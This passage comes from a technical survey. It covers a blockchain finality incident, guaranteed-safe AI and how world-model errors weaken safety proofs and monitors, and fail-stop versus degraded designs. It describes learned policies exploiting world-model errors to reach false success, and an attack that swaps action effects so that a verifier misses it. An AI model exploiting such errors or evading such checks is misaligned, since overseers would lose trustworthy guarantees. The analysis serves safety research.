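Most validators on the invalid chain were not trying to cheat. Their failure was closer to a temporary fault, but the slashing rules treated their old votes as permanent evidence. Voting for the invalid chain was not itself a slashable offence, so operators risked slashing only when they tried to correct the mistake. A signature proves what a validator's software did but not why, so attackers could also claim any exemption made for honest mistakes.

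Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's recovery procedure would not have helped. It starts when replicas detect conflicting finalized histories, and Holesky never had any. In addition, more than two-thirds of the stake had voted for the invalid chain, which exceeds the procedure's fault limit.

A different mix of software might have helped more. If the stake had been split equally among the five execution clients, the three faulty ones would have controlled 60%. Neither chain would have reached two-thirds of the stake, so finality would still have stopped. But no checkpoint on the invalid chain would have been justified, so validators could not have used one as the source of their votes. Once operators had installed the corrected software, they could have voted on the valid chain in the next epoch without breaking either rule.

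ChainSafe had run all its Holesky validators with Geth and afterwards planned to divide them equally among the five clients. The main network had a milder incident on 4 December 2025, when a fault affected Prysm, one of its consensus clients. According to Prysm's *mainnet postmortems*, the variety of clients prevented any noticeable effect on users. They warn that the same fault in a client with more than a third of the network would have interrupted finality, and that a faulty client with more than two-thirds could finalize an invalid chain.

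## How much of a safety guarantee for an AI system survives errors in its world model?

A safety proof for an AI system that acts in the world needs a mathematical description of that world, and any such description is partly wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless proposes building advanced AI systems around such proofs. A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification relative to the model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. For a machine that makes DNA to order, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease, and the verifier would have to show that each order's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit.

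Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that was trained on data and that nobody can inspect is at level 1. A model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and one proven to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics is at level 4. Level 5 uses no model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" expects world models to contain errors and suggests several remedies. The model should include its own uncertainty, using probabilities where they are known and a set of possibilities where they aren't, as with human behaviour. A monitor should compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a backup system if the two differ. The system can also run for a limited time and then stop safely unless the verifier approves it again. According to a footnote, if the model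 is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proven for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

### How one-step errors add up

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let e be the largest such distance between the model's next-state probabilities and the real ones, over all states and actions. If e is 0.01 and the model gives a 3% chance of a collision in the next step, the real chance is at most 4%.

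Now run the same policy, or rule for choosing actions, once in the model and once in reality, from the same starting state. While the two runs are in the same state, the policy chooses actions in the same way, and we can pair up the random outcomes so that both runs move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. They therefore stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᴴ. If they stay together, harm occurs in both or in neither, so the two probabilities of harm differ by at most

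1 − (1 − e)ᴴ ≤ H·e

This is the sum bound for uncertain premises again, with one premise per step.

| Error per step (e) | Steps (H) | H·e | 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 200 | over 100% | 86.6% |

The first row could describe a railway signal controller with few states and well-understood hardware. If its proof limits the probability of harm in the model to 0.01% over 1000 decisions, the real probability is at most 0.11%, which is still a useful bound. The last row could describe a household robot. Even if its model predicts no harm, the real probability of harm could be as high as 86.6% over 200 steps.

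No better bound is possible without more information. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows this using an example with two states, one good and one bad. In the model, the system stays in the good state forever, while in reality it moves to the bad state with probability e at each step and never returns. After H steps, the modeled and true probabilities of being in the good state differ by exactly 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ.

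Lobel and Parr's main result bounds the error in a model's estimate of total reward, where each later step counts for less by a factor γ. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the total can't exceed 100. The older bound, known as the simulation lemma, allows the estimate to be off by 99, which rules out almost nothing. Lobel and Parr's bound allows an error of about 50. The older bound is looser because its proof counts the same probability as going wrong repeatedly, even after all of it has already gone wrong.

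### Measuring distance between states

Total variation distance treats any two different states as equally far apart. If a model predicts that a robot will stop at exactly 2 metres and it stops at 2.001 metres, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, and the bound is useless after a single step.

An *approximate simulation relation* pairs real states with model states that are at most some distance ε apart. For every step the real system can take from a paired state, the model must have a step that leads to another such pair. Every real run then stays within ε of some run of the model, however long it lasts. If the verifier proves that the model stays more than ε away from every obstacle, the real system never hits one.

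Suppose a robot's predicted and real positions start out the same. At each step, its steering halves any gap between them, while model error adds up to 1 centimetre. The gap can never exceed 2 centimetres, because half of 2 plus 1 is 2, so the verifier only has to treat each obstacle as 2 centimetres larger on every side. If the gap instead grew by 10% per step, it could reach more than 11 metres after 50 steps. How much of the guarantee survives depends on whether the system corrects errors or amplifies them, as with disturbance bounds in control theory.

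Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate (2017) extended this method to systems with random behaviour, and allowed the match to fail with a small probability δ at each step. The guarantee needs a fixed safety distance, plus an allowance of about H·δ for failed matches. This can be far better than H·e, because small position errors no longer count as complete failures. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision for the next generation of agents. It argues that agents should learn models with measurable errors of this kind, and points to early research that does so.

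### Planning for many models at once

A planner can also use a set of models and choose the policy with the best worst-case result across them. Researchers call this a robust Markov decision process. At each step, the calculation uses the next-state probabilities from the set that are worst for the system.

Suppose a robot can take a short route of 5 steps, with a 1% chance of harm according to its model, or a long route of 50 steps, with a 0.1% chance. Adding H·e to each chance gives these upper bounds.

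| Error per step (e) | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 1.05% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 50.1% |

A planner that minimises this bound takes the long route in the first two rows and the short one in the last two. If the specification allows at most a 2% chance of harm, neither route qualifies in the last row, and the robot has to stay where it is. This may be unnecessary, because the real world is seldom the worst member of the set at every step. Related methods penalise a policy for entering states where the model is uncertain. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) argues that such caution limits exploration and generalisation, which are much of the reason for learning a model.

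The result is a threshold guarantee, which ends at the edge of the set of models.

### Errors that a policy seeks out

The e in these bounds is the largest error anywhere. Engineers can seldom measure that, so they usually measure the average error on test data. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the simulation lemma that uses an average, but that average is over the states and actions the policy reaches in the model, so a different policy can have a very different average.

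Suppose a model of a maze is perfect except for one wall, which it treats as an open passage. In random test runs, a robot hits that wall once in 10,000 steps, so the model's average error is 0.0001, which suggests a risk of only 1% for a trip of 100 steps. But the passage is a shortcut in the model, so a robot that plans the fastest route will plan to go through the wall on every trip.

Researchers call this *model exploitation*. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a well-known case from 2018, in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game where monsters shoot fireballs. The agent found a way to move that, in some runs, kept the monsters from ever firing. It could also extinguish fireballs already in the air, but neither trick worked in the real game.

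*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this possibility is nearly universal. Unless two models rank all policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same value, there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. The theorem covers any sufficiently rich set of policies, including the set of all nearly optimal ones. It doesn't show that the disagreement is large, so the paper also calculates how far ahead a planner can look before a serious one becomes possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a disagreement counts as serious when it exceeds one step's maximum reward on both sides, the safe horizon is

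1 + 1/√e

For e = 0.01 this is 11 steps, and for e = 0.0001 it is 101. Making the model a hundred times as accurate therefore extends the planning horizon only about tenfold.

Robotics researchers have recently found the same problem. *WoVR* (2026) trains a robot's policy on imagined video from a world model. Errors build up over long imagined runs until the model shows success where the real robot would fail, and training then rewards the policy for it. *WoVR* reduces this by starting imagined runs near the critical moments of a task. Its successor, *WoVR+* (2026), raised success on a four-stage phone-packaging task from 30% to 75%, but it changed several things at once, so the gain can't all be credited to reducing exploitation of the model's errors. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, describes another system that feeds the improved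 policy's runs back into the model, because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits.

An attacker can create errors in a world model. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes an attack that swaps the effects of two actions in a model. If "speed up" stops the car in the altered model, a car that learns from that model will choose "speed up" when it needs to stop. Its policy is optimal in the altered model, so a verifier using the same model would find nothing wrong.

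Some planners don't exploit their model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards in a two-link pendulum swing-up task, using three trained policies with ten test runs each. It suggests that the short planning horizon and replanning at every step helped. *GreenWAM* (2026) reviewed 20 failures of a robot in familiar scenes. In 19 of them, the robot had correctly imagined what would happen but still chose the wrong actions. In altered scenes, 13 of 20 failures came from how it saw or imagined the scene. So the model's errors mattered more when the environment had changed, which is also when a guarantee based on the old environment is least reliable.

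### Repairing the model where it matters

If exploitation concentrates on a few errors, engineers can look for them first. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) trains a model on inputs altered to make its predictions as bad as possible. *PROWL* (2026) rewards a second policy for finding situations the model predicts badly. When the researchers gave that policy too much freedom, it learned to swing the camera around wildly, which produced large errors that were of little use for training the model.

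Bhamidipaty and colleagues repair world models with preferences instead of new data. A judge compares two runs generated by the model and picks the more physically realistic one. The method chooses runs from regions where the model is most uncertain. In their experiments, the judge was a program with access to the true rules. With 1600 judgments, accuracy in the largest maze rose from 87.9% to 94.9% per transition. If errors were independent, the chance of predicting 20 transitions in a row correctly would rise from about 8% to 35%, which is still far too low for a safety proof. The experiment also didn't measure whether a policy could exploit the remaining errors.

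An agent may never correct an error in its world model, even if it keeps learning from its own experience. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) analyse agents for which the true model is not among the models they can consider. Such an agent settles on the model that best fits the data its own actions produce, and those data can keep confirming the error. For example, a robot whose model wrongly marks a corridor as blocked never enters the corridor, so it never collects the data that would show it is open.

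### What a certified radius covers

The controller, and often the world model, contains neural networks. Verifiers can sometimes prove that a network's answer for a particular input won't change if the input changes by less than a distance r, called the *certified radius*. If the top label's score exceeds the next highest by a margin m, and that margin can change by at most L per unit change in the input, then r = m/L. For example, if m = 2 and L = 4, the radius is 0.5.

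For large networks, this often gives a very small radius. *Randomised smoothing*, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight bound in 2019, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, the radius is

r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. The winning label's probability is guaranteed to be at least 91% at a distance of 0.5 and 63% at a distance of 1. It may fall below half beyond 1.16, and the answer can then change. The vote weakens gradually, but the promise about the answer ends at a threshold.

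The certificate covers one input at a time and doesn't show that the model's answer is right. Its radius is usually a limit on the total change in pixel values, so fog or a slight turn of the camera can move an image well outside it without making the image harder for a person to recognise.

Rounding can break a certificate even inside the certified radius, because many proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round almost every result. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) adjusted the brightness of images until a verifier could only just certify them. They then searched near the edge of the certified region and found images that the network misclassified. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, Voráček and Hein (2023) constructed an example with a certified radius of 1.26 and a wrong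 answer at a distance of 0.8.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, concludes that proofs which treat computer arithmetic as exact are irrelevant to real networks. That seems too strong, since a verifier can allow for rounding. Voráček and Hein's corrected method runs nearly as fast as the original and gave very similar radii on the networks they tested. The talk's other objection, that networks with billions of parameters are far too large for current verifiers, is harder to answer.

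### When new data differ from old data

Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee for a model of any size. An engineer records the model's prediction errors on past cases it wasn't trained on. With 99 such errors, the next error has at least a 90% probability of being no larger than the 90th smallest. The only assumption is that the past cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, so the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100.

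Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, worked out what remains when this assumption fails. If the target is a coverage of 1 − α, the real coverage is at least

1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)

Here wᵢ is the weight the engineer gives to past case i, and the weights sum to less than 1. dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole data set and the same data set with case i and the new case swapped. This distance is zero if the cases are exchangeable.

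In the simplest case, which needs no weights, the past cases are independent draws from one distribution and the new case comes from another at distance e. This difference in one draw can change the probability of any event by at most e, so a 90% guarantee becomes at least 85% when e is 0.05. The guarantee weakens gradually as e grows and is empty once e reaches 0.9.

Giving recent cases more weight helps when the environment drifts. Suppose each case's distribution differs from the one before by at most 0.0001. With equal weights on the last 10,000 cases, the formula allows a loss of more than 60 percentage points. If each case instead gets 1% less weight than the one after it, the loss is at most 2 × 0.0001/0.01, or 2 points. The bound then depends mainly on the last few hundred cases, so it is noisier. *Neural Barriers* makes a similar tradeoff by relying on about a second of recent errors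 for its quadrotor.

The guarantee also has limits when nothing shifts. It is an average, so a system with 90% coverage overall might have 99% in clear weather and very little in fog. A controller that needs 200 correct bounds in a row gets little assurance from 90% coverage on each. A policy that chooses where to go next by optimising against the model also chooses the new cases, so e may be large even though the environment hasn't changed.

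### Can anyone know how wrong the model is?

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that anyone can build world models good enough for such proofs. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that the proofs will apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of the world, and at best for short periods. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered its software's internal design but not the landing. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal only moves the problem, because developers must then show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers asked directly what could go wrong, and doubts that biology is close to supporting proofs that a DNA sequence is safe.

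*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that a model can be sound without being exact. The claim "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. The paper also mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. Its model represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. This is good evidence that crude models can be useful, but the springs had no proven error bound, and an error would lose a point rather than cause a catastrophe.

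Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong.

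The disagreement is over how small developers can show e to be. To keep the added risk below 1% over 10,000 steps, e must be at most one in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that a single unmodelled outcome is that rare takes about three million trials in which it never happens, and those trials cover only one action in one state. Developers could show that e is this small for digital hardware, or wherever well-tested physics limits what can happen. For human behaviour, they would have to allow for a broad set of possibilities, and might then find that no useful policy meets the safety requirement.

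Monitoring can make up for some errors in the world model. If the errors appear gradually, as with a slowly wearing brake, a monitor can switch to a backup controller in time. In Lobel and Parr's two-state example, however, the harm itself is the first visible sign of error. The reply to critics suggests a version of the Simplex design in which the verifier checks only that the backup could still recover the system over the next two steps or so. This makes each proof much easier, but the backup's guarantee still depends on a model.

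### Where the funded work stands

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's research funding agency. It originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems such as energy networks under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part that would have paid £18 million for specialised machine-learning research. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that ordinary AI models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

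In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, new director Nora Ammann moves funding to tools for writing and checking proofs. She now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. ARIA also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme ends in late 2027.

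ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not to the difficulty of modelling the world. But they also move the work to cybersecurity, where the world model is easier to get right because much of a program's environment is other software with written rules. World models for the open-ended physical world remain a research goal, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes them as challenging to construct. The cybersecurity teams must state the threats and assumptions that their proofs cover, and a separate team will attack each verified system.

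## What does gradual degradation cost, and when is a clean stop better?

Designs that degrade gradually have drawbacks, some of which affect a system even while all its assumptions hold. For feedback controllers, an exact law describes one of these drawbacks.

### Moving sensitivity around

Feedback multiplies the effect of each disturbance by a factor, the sensitivity |S|, which depends on how quickly the disturbance varies. At a frequency where |S| is 0.5, the controller halves disturbances, and where |S| is 2, it doubles them. Suppose a system is stable without its controller and the loop's response fades quickly enough at high frequencies. Bode's sensitivity integral then states that

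∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

over all frequencies ω from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where the controller suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two must balance. Stein (2003) compares the control engineer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never gets rid of any.

For example, suppose a controller halves every disturbance slower than 10 radians per second (about 1.6 cycles per second). The logarithm of that reduction, added up over those frequencies, is 10 × ln 2, or 6.9, and it must be offset by an equal total of amplification at other frequencies. If the hardware follows commands accurately only up to 40 radians per second, the amplification has to fall between 10 and 40. Spread evenly over that range, it multiplies disturbances by e^(6.9/30), or 1.26. Cutting the slow disturbances to a tenth instead would raise that factor to 2.15. In theory,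 the engineer could spread the amplification very thinly over higher frequencies, but Stein points out that real hardware doesn't respond predictably enough there.

Unstable systems start with extra dirt. The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, would diverge from level flight at a rate of about 6 per second without its controller, and this raises the integral from 0 to 6π. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, goes through Stein's estimate. With usable hardware up to 40 radians per second and good performance up to 3, the peak amplification is about

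e^((6π + 3)/40) ≈ 1.73

For a stable aircraft with the same hardware, the peak would be 1.08. A peak of 1.73 guarantees a phase margin (the extra lag the loop can tolerate) of only 34°, while the usual requirement is 45°. Stein recalls that the design teams argued for years about what the others were doing wrong, although this calculation would have shown them that the requirement was barely achievable. Grauer disputes some of the reasons for the figure of 40, but detailed models of the aircraft at Mach 0.9 also have phase margins of only about 35°.

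The law fixes only the total, so a designer can still choose the frequencies at which disturbances are amplified. Amplification does little harm at frequencies where disturbances are rare, and faster hardware lets the designer spread it over more frequencies, with less at each. But to know where disturbances are rare, the designer has to make another assumption about the environment.

### Trusting a prediction too exactly

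Algorithms that use predictions face a similar choice. In the one-way trading problem, a trader changes dollars into euros while the exchange rate moves unpredictably between 1 and a known maximum, and must change any remaining dollars at the final rate. The trader's ratio is the best possible profit in hindsight divided by the actual profit, so lower is better. A forecast of the highest rate can help. An algorithm's *consistency* is its worst ratio when the forecast is perfect, and its *robustness* is its worst ratio across all forecasts, right or wrong. An algorithm is *Pareto-optimal* if no other algorithm improves one without worsening the other.

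In 2024, Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues proved in *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that every Pareto-optimal algorithm for this problem is brittle, meaning that an arbitrarily small forecast error can push the ratio to its worst value.

The trader earns most at the predicted peak by keeping as many dollars as possible until then. Suppose the maximum rate is 100, the forecast is 67.8, and the trader wants a ratio of at most 4 in every case. While the rate climbs, the trader sells only enough to keep the ratio at 4 if the rate collapses. When the rate reaches 67.8, the trader sells all the remaining dollars. If the rate instead peaks at 67.7 and then collapses, the trader has to sell those dollars at a low rate.

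Elenter and colleagues fix this by letting the user set a *profile*, the highest acceptable ratio for each range of actual peaks. Their algorithm finds a strategy that meets the profile or determines that none exists. In their test, the profile required the lowest achievable ratio when the peak was within about 10% of the forecast, and a ratio of at most 4 otherwise. Their formulas give these ratios when the rate climbs steadily to its peak and then falls to 1.

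| Highest rate reached | Ignoring the forecast | Pareto-optimal | With the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 67.7 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 67.8 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 74 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

At 67.7, the Pareto-optimal trader does worse than one who ignored the forecast. The profile loses a little when the forecast is exact or slightly too low, and gains much more when it is slightly too high. Over 100 random cases with errors of up to 10%, it improved the ratio by 22% on average. That seems well worth the small loss, since real forecasts are almost never exact.

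Later work shows that what must be given up for gradual degradation depends on the problem. In *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Benomar and Perchet (2025) consider a searcher on a long road with a forecast of a target's location. One Pareto-optimal algorithm walks at most 3 times the necessary distance if the forecast is exact, and at most 9 times otherwise. It turns round at the predicted spot, so if the target is one step further on, the searcher explores the other direction before coming back. Overshooting the predicted spot by a random amount can avoid this detour. With one setting, the expected distance walked is at most 4 times the necessary distance if the forecast is exact, and at most 4.24 times if the target is 1% further away.

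Sometimes an algorithm can be made to degrade gradually without weakening its guarantee for an exact forecast or its worst-case guarantee. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (Benomar, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) studies a seller who must accept a single price between 1 and 100. One version of its algorithm guarantees 21.5% of the best price if the forecast is exact, 19.4% if the forecast is 10% too low, and 4.6% whatever happens. An older algorithm with the same exact-forecast and worst-case guarantees could drop straight from 21.5% to 4.6%. For scheduling jobs of unknown length, *Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions* (2026) leaves open whether its Pareto-optimal algorithm is brittle in this way.

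### Stopping or carrying on

A *fail-stop* system halts at the first error it detects. The alternative is a reduced mode, which keeps some functions going.

A stationary train is usually safe, so stopping is a sensible response to a fault in its position sensor. The train could instead continue slowly on an estimate of its position, but if the estimate were wrong, the train might pass a red signal before anyone noticed. A stop is hard to overlook, and staff can usually inspect the fault and then let the train proceed slowly, with the driver watching the track. Stopping immediately isn't always right, since a burning train should leave a tunnel before it stops.

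An aircraft in flight has no such resting state. At Mach 0.9, a small pitch error in an uncontrolled X-29 would double about every 0.14 seconds, too fast for a pilot to correct. The aircraft therefore had a simpler analog backup for its digital controller. According to Grauer's figures for that speed, the normal mode stayed stable if the controls had only 46% of their expected effect, while the backup needed 61%. For a pilot trying to land, that smaller margin is much better than no controller.

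A reduced mode is more dangerous if it looks like normal operation. During an outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, two versions of its software responded differently to the same fault (Cloudflare, 2025). The software gives each visitor a score, with low scores indicating a likely bot, using a file that lists about 60 features. A database change added duplicates that pushed the file past the limit of 200 features. The new version crashed and showed visitors error pages. The old version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that block bots turned away many real people.

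Websites that didn't use the scores were better off on the old version, because the fault didn't affect them there. During the outage, engineers moved two internal services back to it. Still, if every website had been on the old version, engineers would presumably have taken longer to notice the fault. Cloudflare ended the outage by restoring an earlier copy of the file. The software could have done much the same by rejecting the oversized file, raising an alarm and continuing with the last good copy.

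Backup rules can also miss a failure when the failing system still responds. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a support website that could bypass its account system if that system failed to respond. During the disruption, the account system returned invalid responses instead, so the bypass never started and the website locked out legitimate customers.

### Backups that make an outage worse

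Fallback code may go years without running, so its bugs stay hidden until something else has already gone wrong. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* gives an example from around 2001. Amazon's shopping site showed delivery times, which each web server kept in a cache (a local store of recent answers). If the cache failed, the server queried the main database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The direct queries locked up the database, which took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no delivery times.

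In a *metastable failure*, a system stays overloaded after the original cause has gone, because the overload creates more work. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 of these failures at 11 organisations. It attributes at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade to this pattern. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days. In over half the cases, programs kept the failure going by retrying failed requests. Engineers often had to turn work away before the system could recover.

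*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests per second and normally receives 5. Clients give up on a request after 5 seconds and retry up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests per second for ten minutes and then returns to 5.

| Queue limit | Wait when the queue is full | After the surge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 requests | 15 seconds | did not recover in the remaining 30 minutes |
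| 35 requests | 3.5 seconds | recovered |

With the long queue, the server spends its time on requests that clients have already abandoned, while retries can raise the load from 5 to as many as 30 requests per second. With the short queue, the server cleanly refuses more requests during the surge but answers the rest in time, so the service as a whole degrades gradually.

The AWS outage of October 2025 followed the same pattern. A fault in a database's address records lasted just over two and a half hours. After engineers fixed it, a system that manages physical servers tried to re-establish contact with all of them, but the attempts took so long that they expired and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established recovery procedure and took about three hours to restore contact by limiting new work and restarting machines. Customers could not fully resume launching new servers until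 more than 11 hours after the original repair. Automatic failover made the outage worse by removing healthy equipment from service, until engineers switched it off.

Companies write public reports about outages and seldom about failures that a fallback prevented, so these cases don't show that fallback usually does harm. Isaacs and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, report that retries, queues and similar mechanisms prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in public clouds.

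To reduce these hazards, AWS recommends running the backup all the time, for example by sending requests to both versions and randomly choosing which answer to use. Engineers then find the backup's bugs during normal operation, and its load doesn't jump in an emergency. A Simplex backup controller also needs regular use, because its safety proof may not cover the switch that activates it. Another remedy is to deliver data before anyone needs it. AWS sends security credentials to its customers' servers hours before the old ones expire, so a short interruption has no effect.

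### Choosing between them

A clean stop suits a system that has a safe state and can reach it quickly. A payment network, for instance, can pause, and its designers may accept more pauses to get fewer conflicting payments. An aircraft needs a reduced mode that lasts until it can land, so designers should test that mode as thoroughly as the normal one.

Stopping also depends on detecting the violation. A monitor can't detect a drifting sensor if it has nothing to compare the readings with, and no observation can prove that a liveness assumption has failed. The designer has to build in tolerance for such violations from the start. If a violation is easy to detect but hard to interpret, as with Cloudflare's oversized file, rejecting the bad input is safer than using it.

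Accidents and attacks need different designs. A server that makes at most two errors per overload may be acceptable if overloads are rare accidents, but an attacker can cause a thousand overloads and get up to two thousand errors. If each error gives away something valuable, the system should refuse the operation. Cloudflare's login service did this during the outage, when every failed login ended at an error page and none of those users reached the protected application. But if one malformed request can halt a whole server, an attacker can use it to deny service to everyone, so the server should reject that request and keep serving the others.

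Gradual degradation is most useful when harm grows with the size of the error. Ten late parcels, for example, are roughly ten times as bad as one. It helps much less when the harm happens all at once. Suppose stopping a train costs £5,000 in delays and a collision would cost £50 million. Continuing with a known fault is cheaper on average only if the chance of a collision is below 1 in 10,000, and engineers can rarely show that for a fault they have only just detected.
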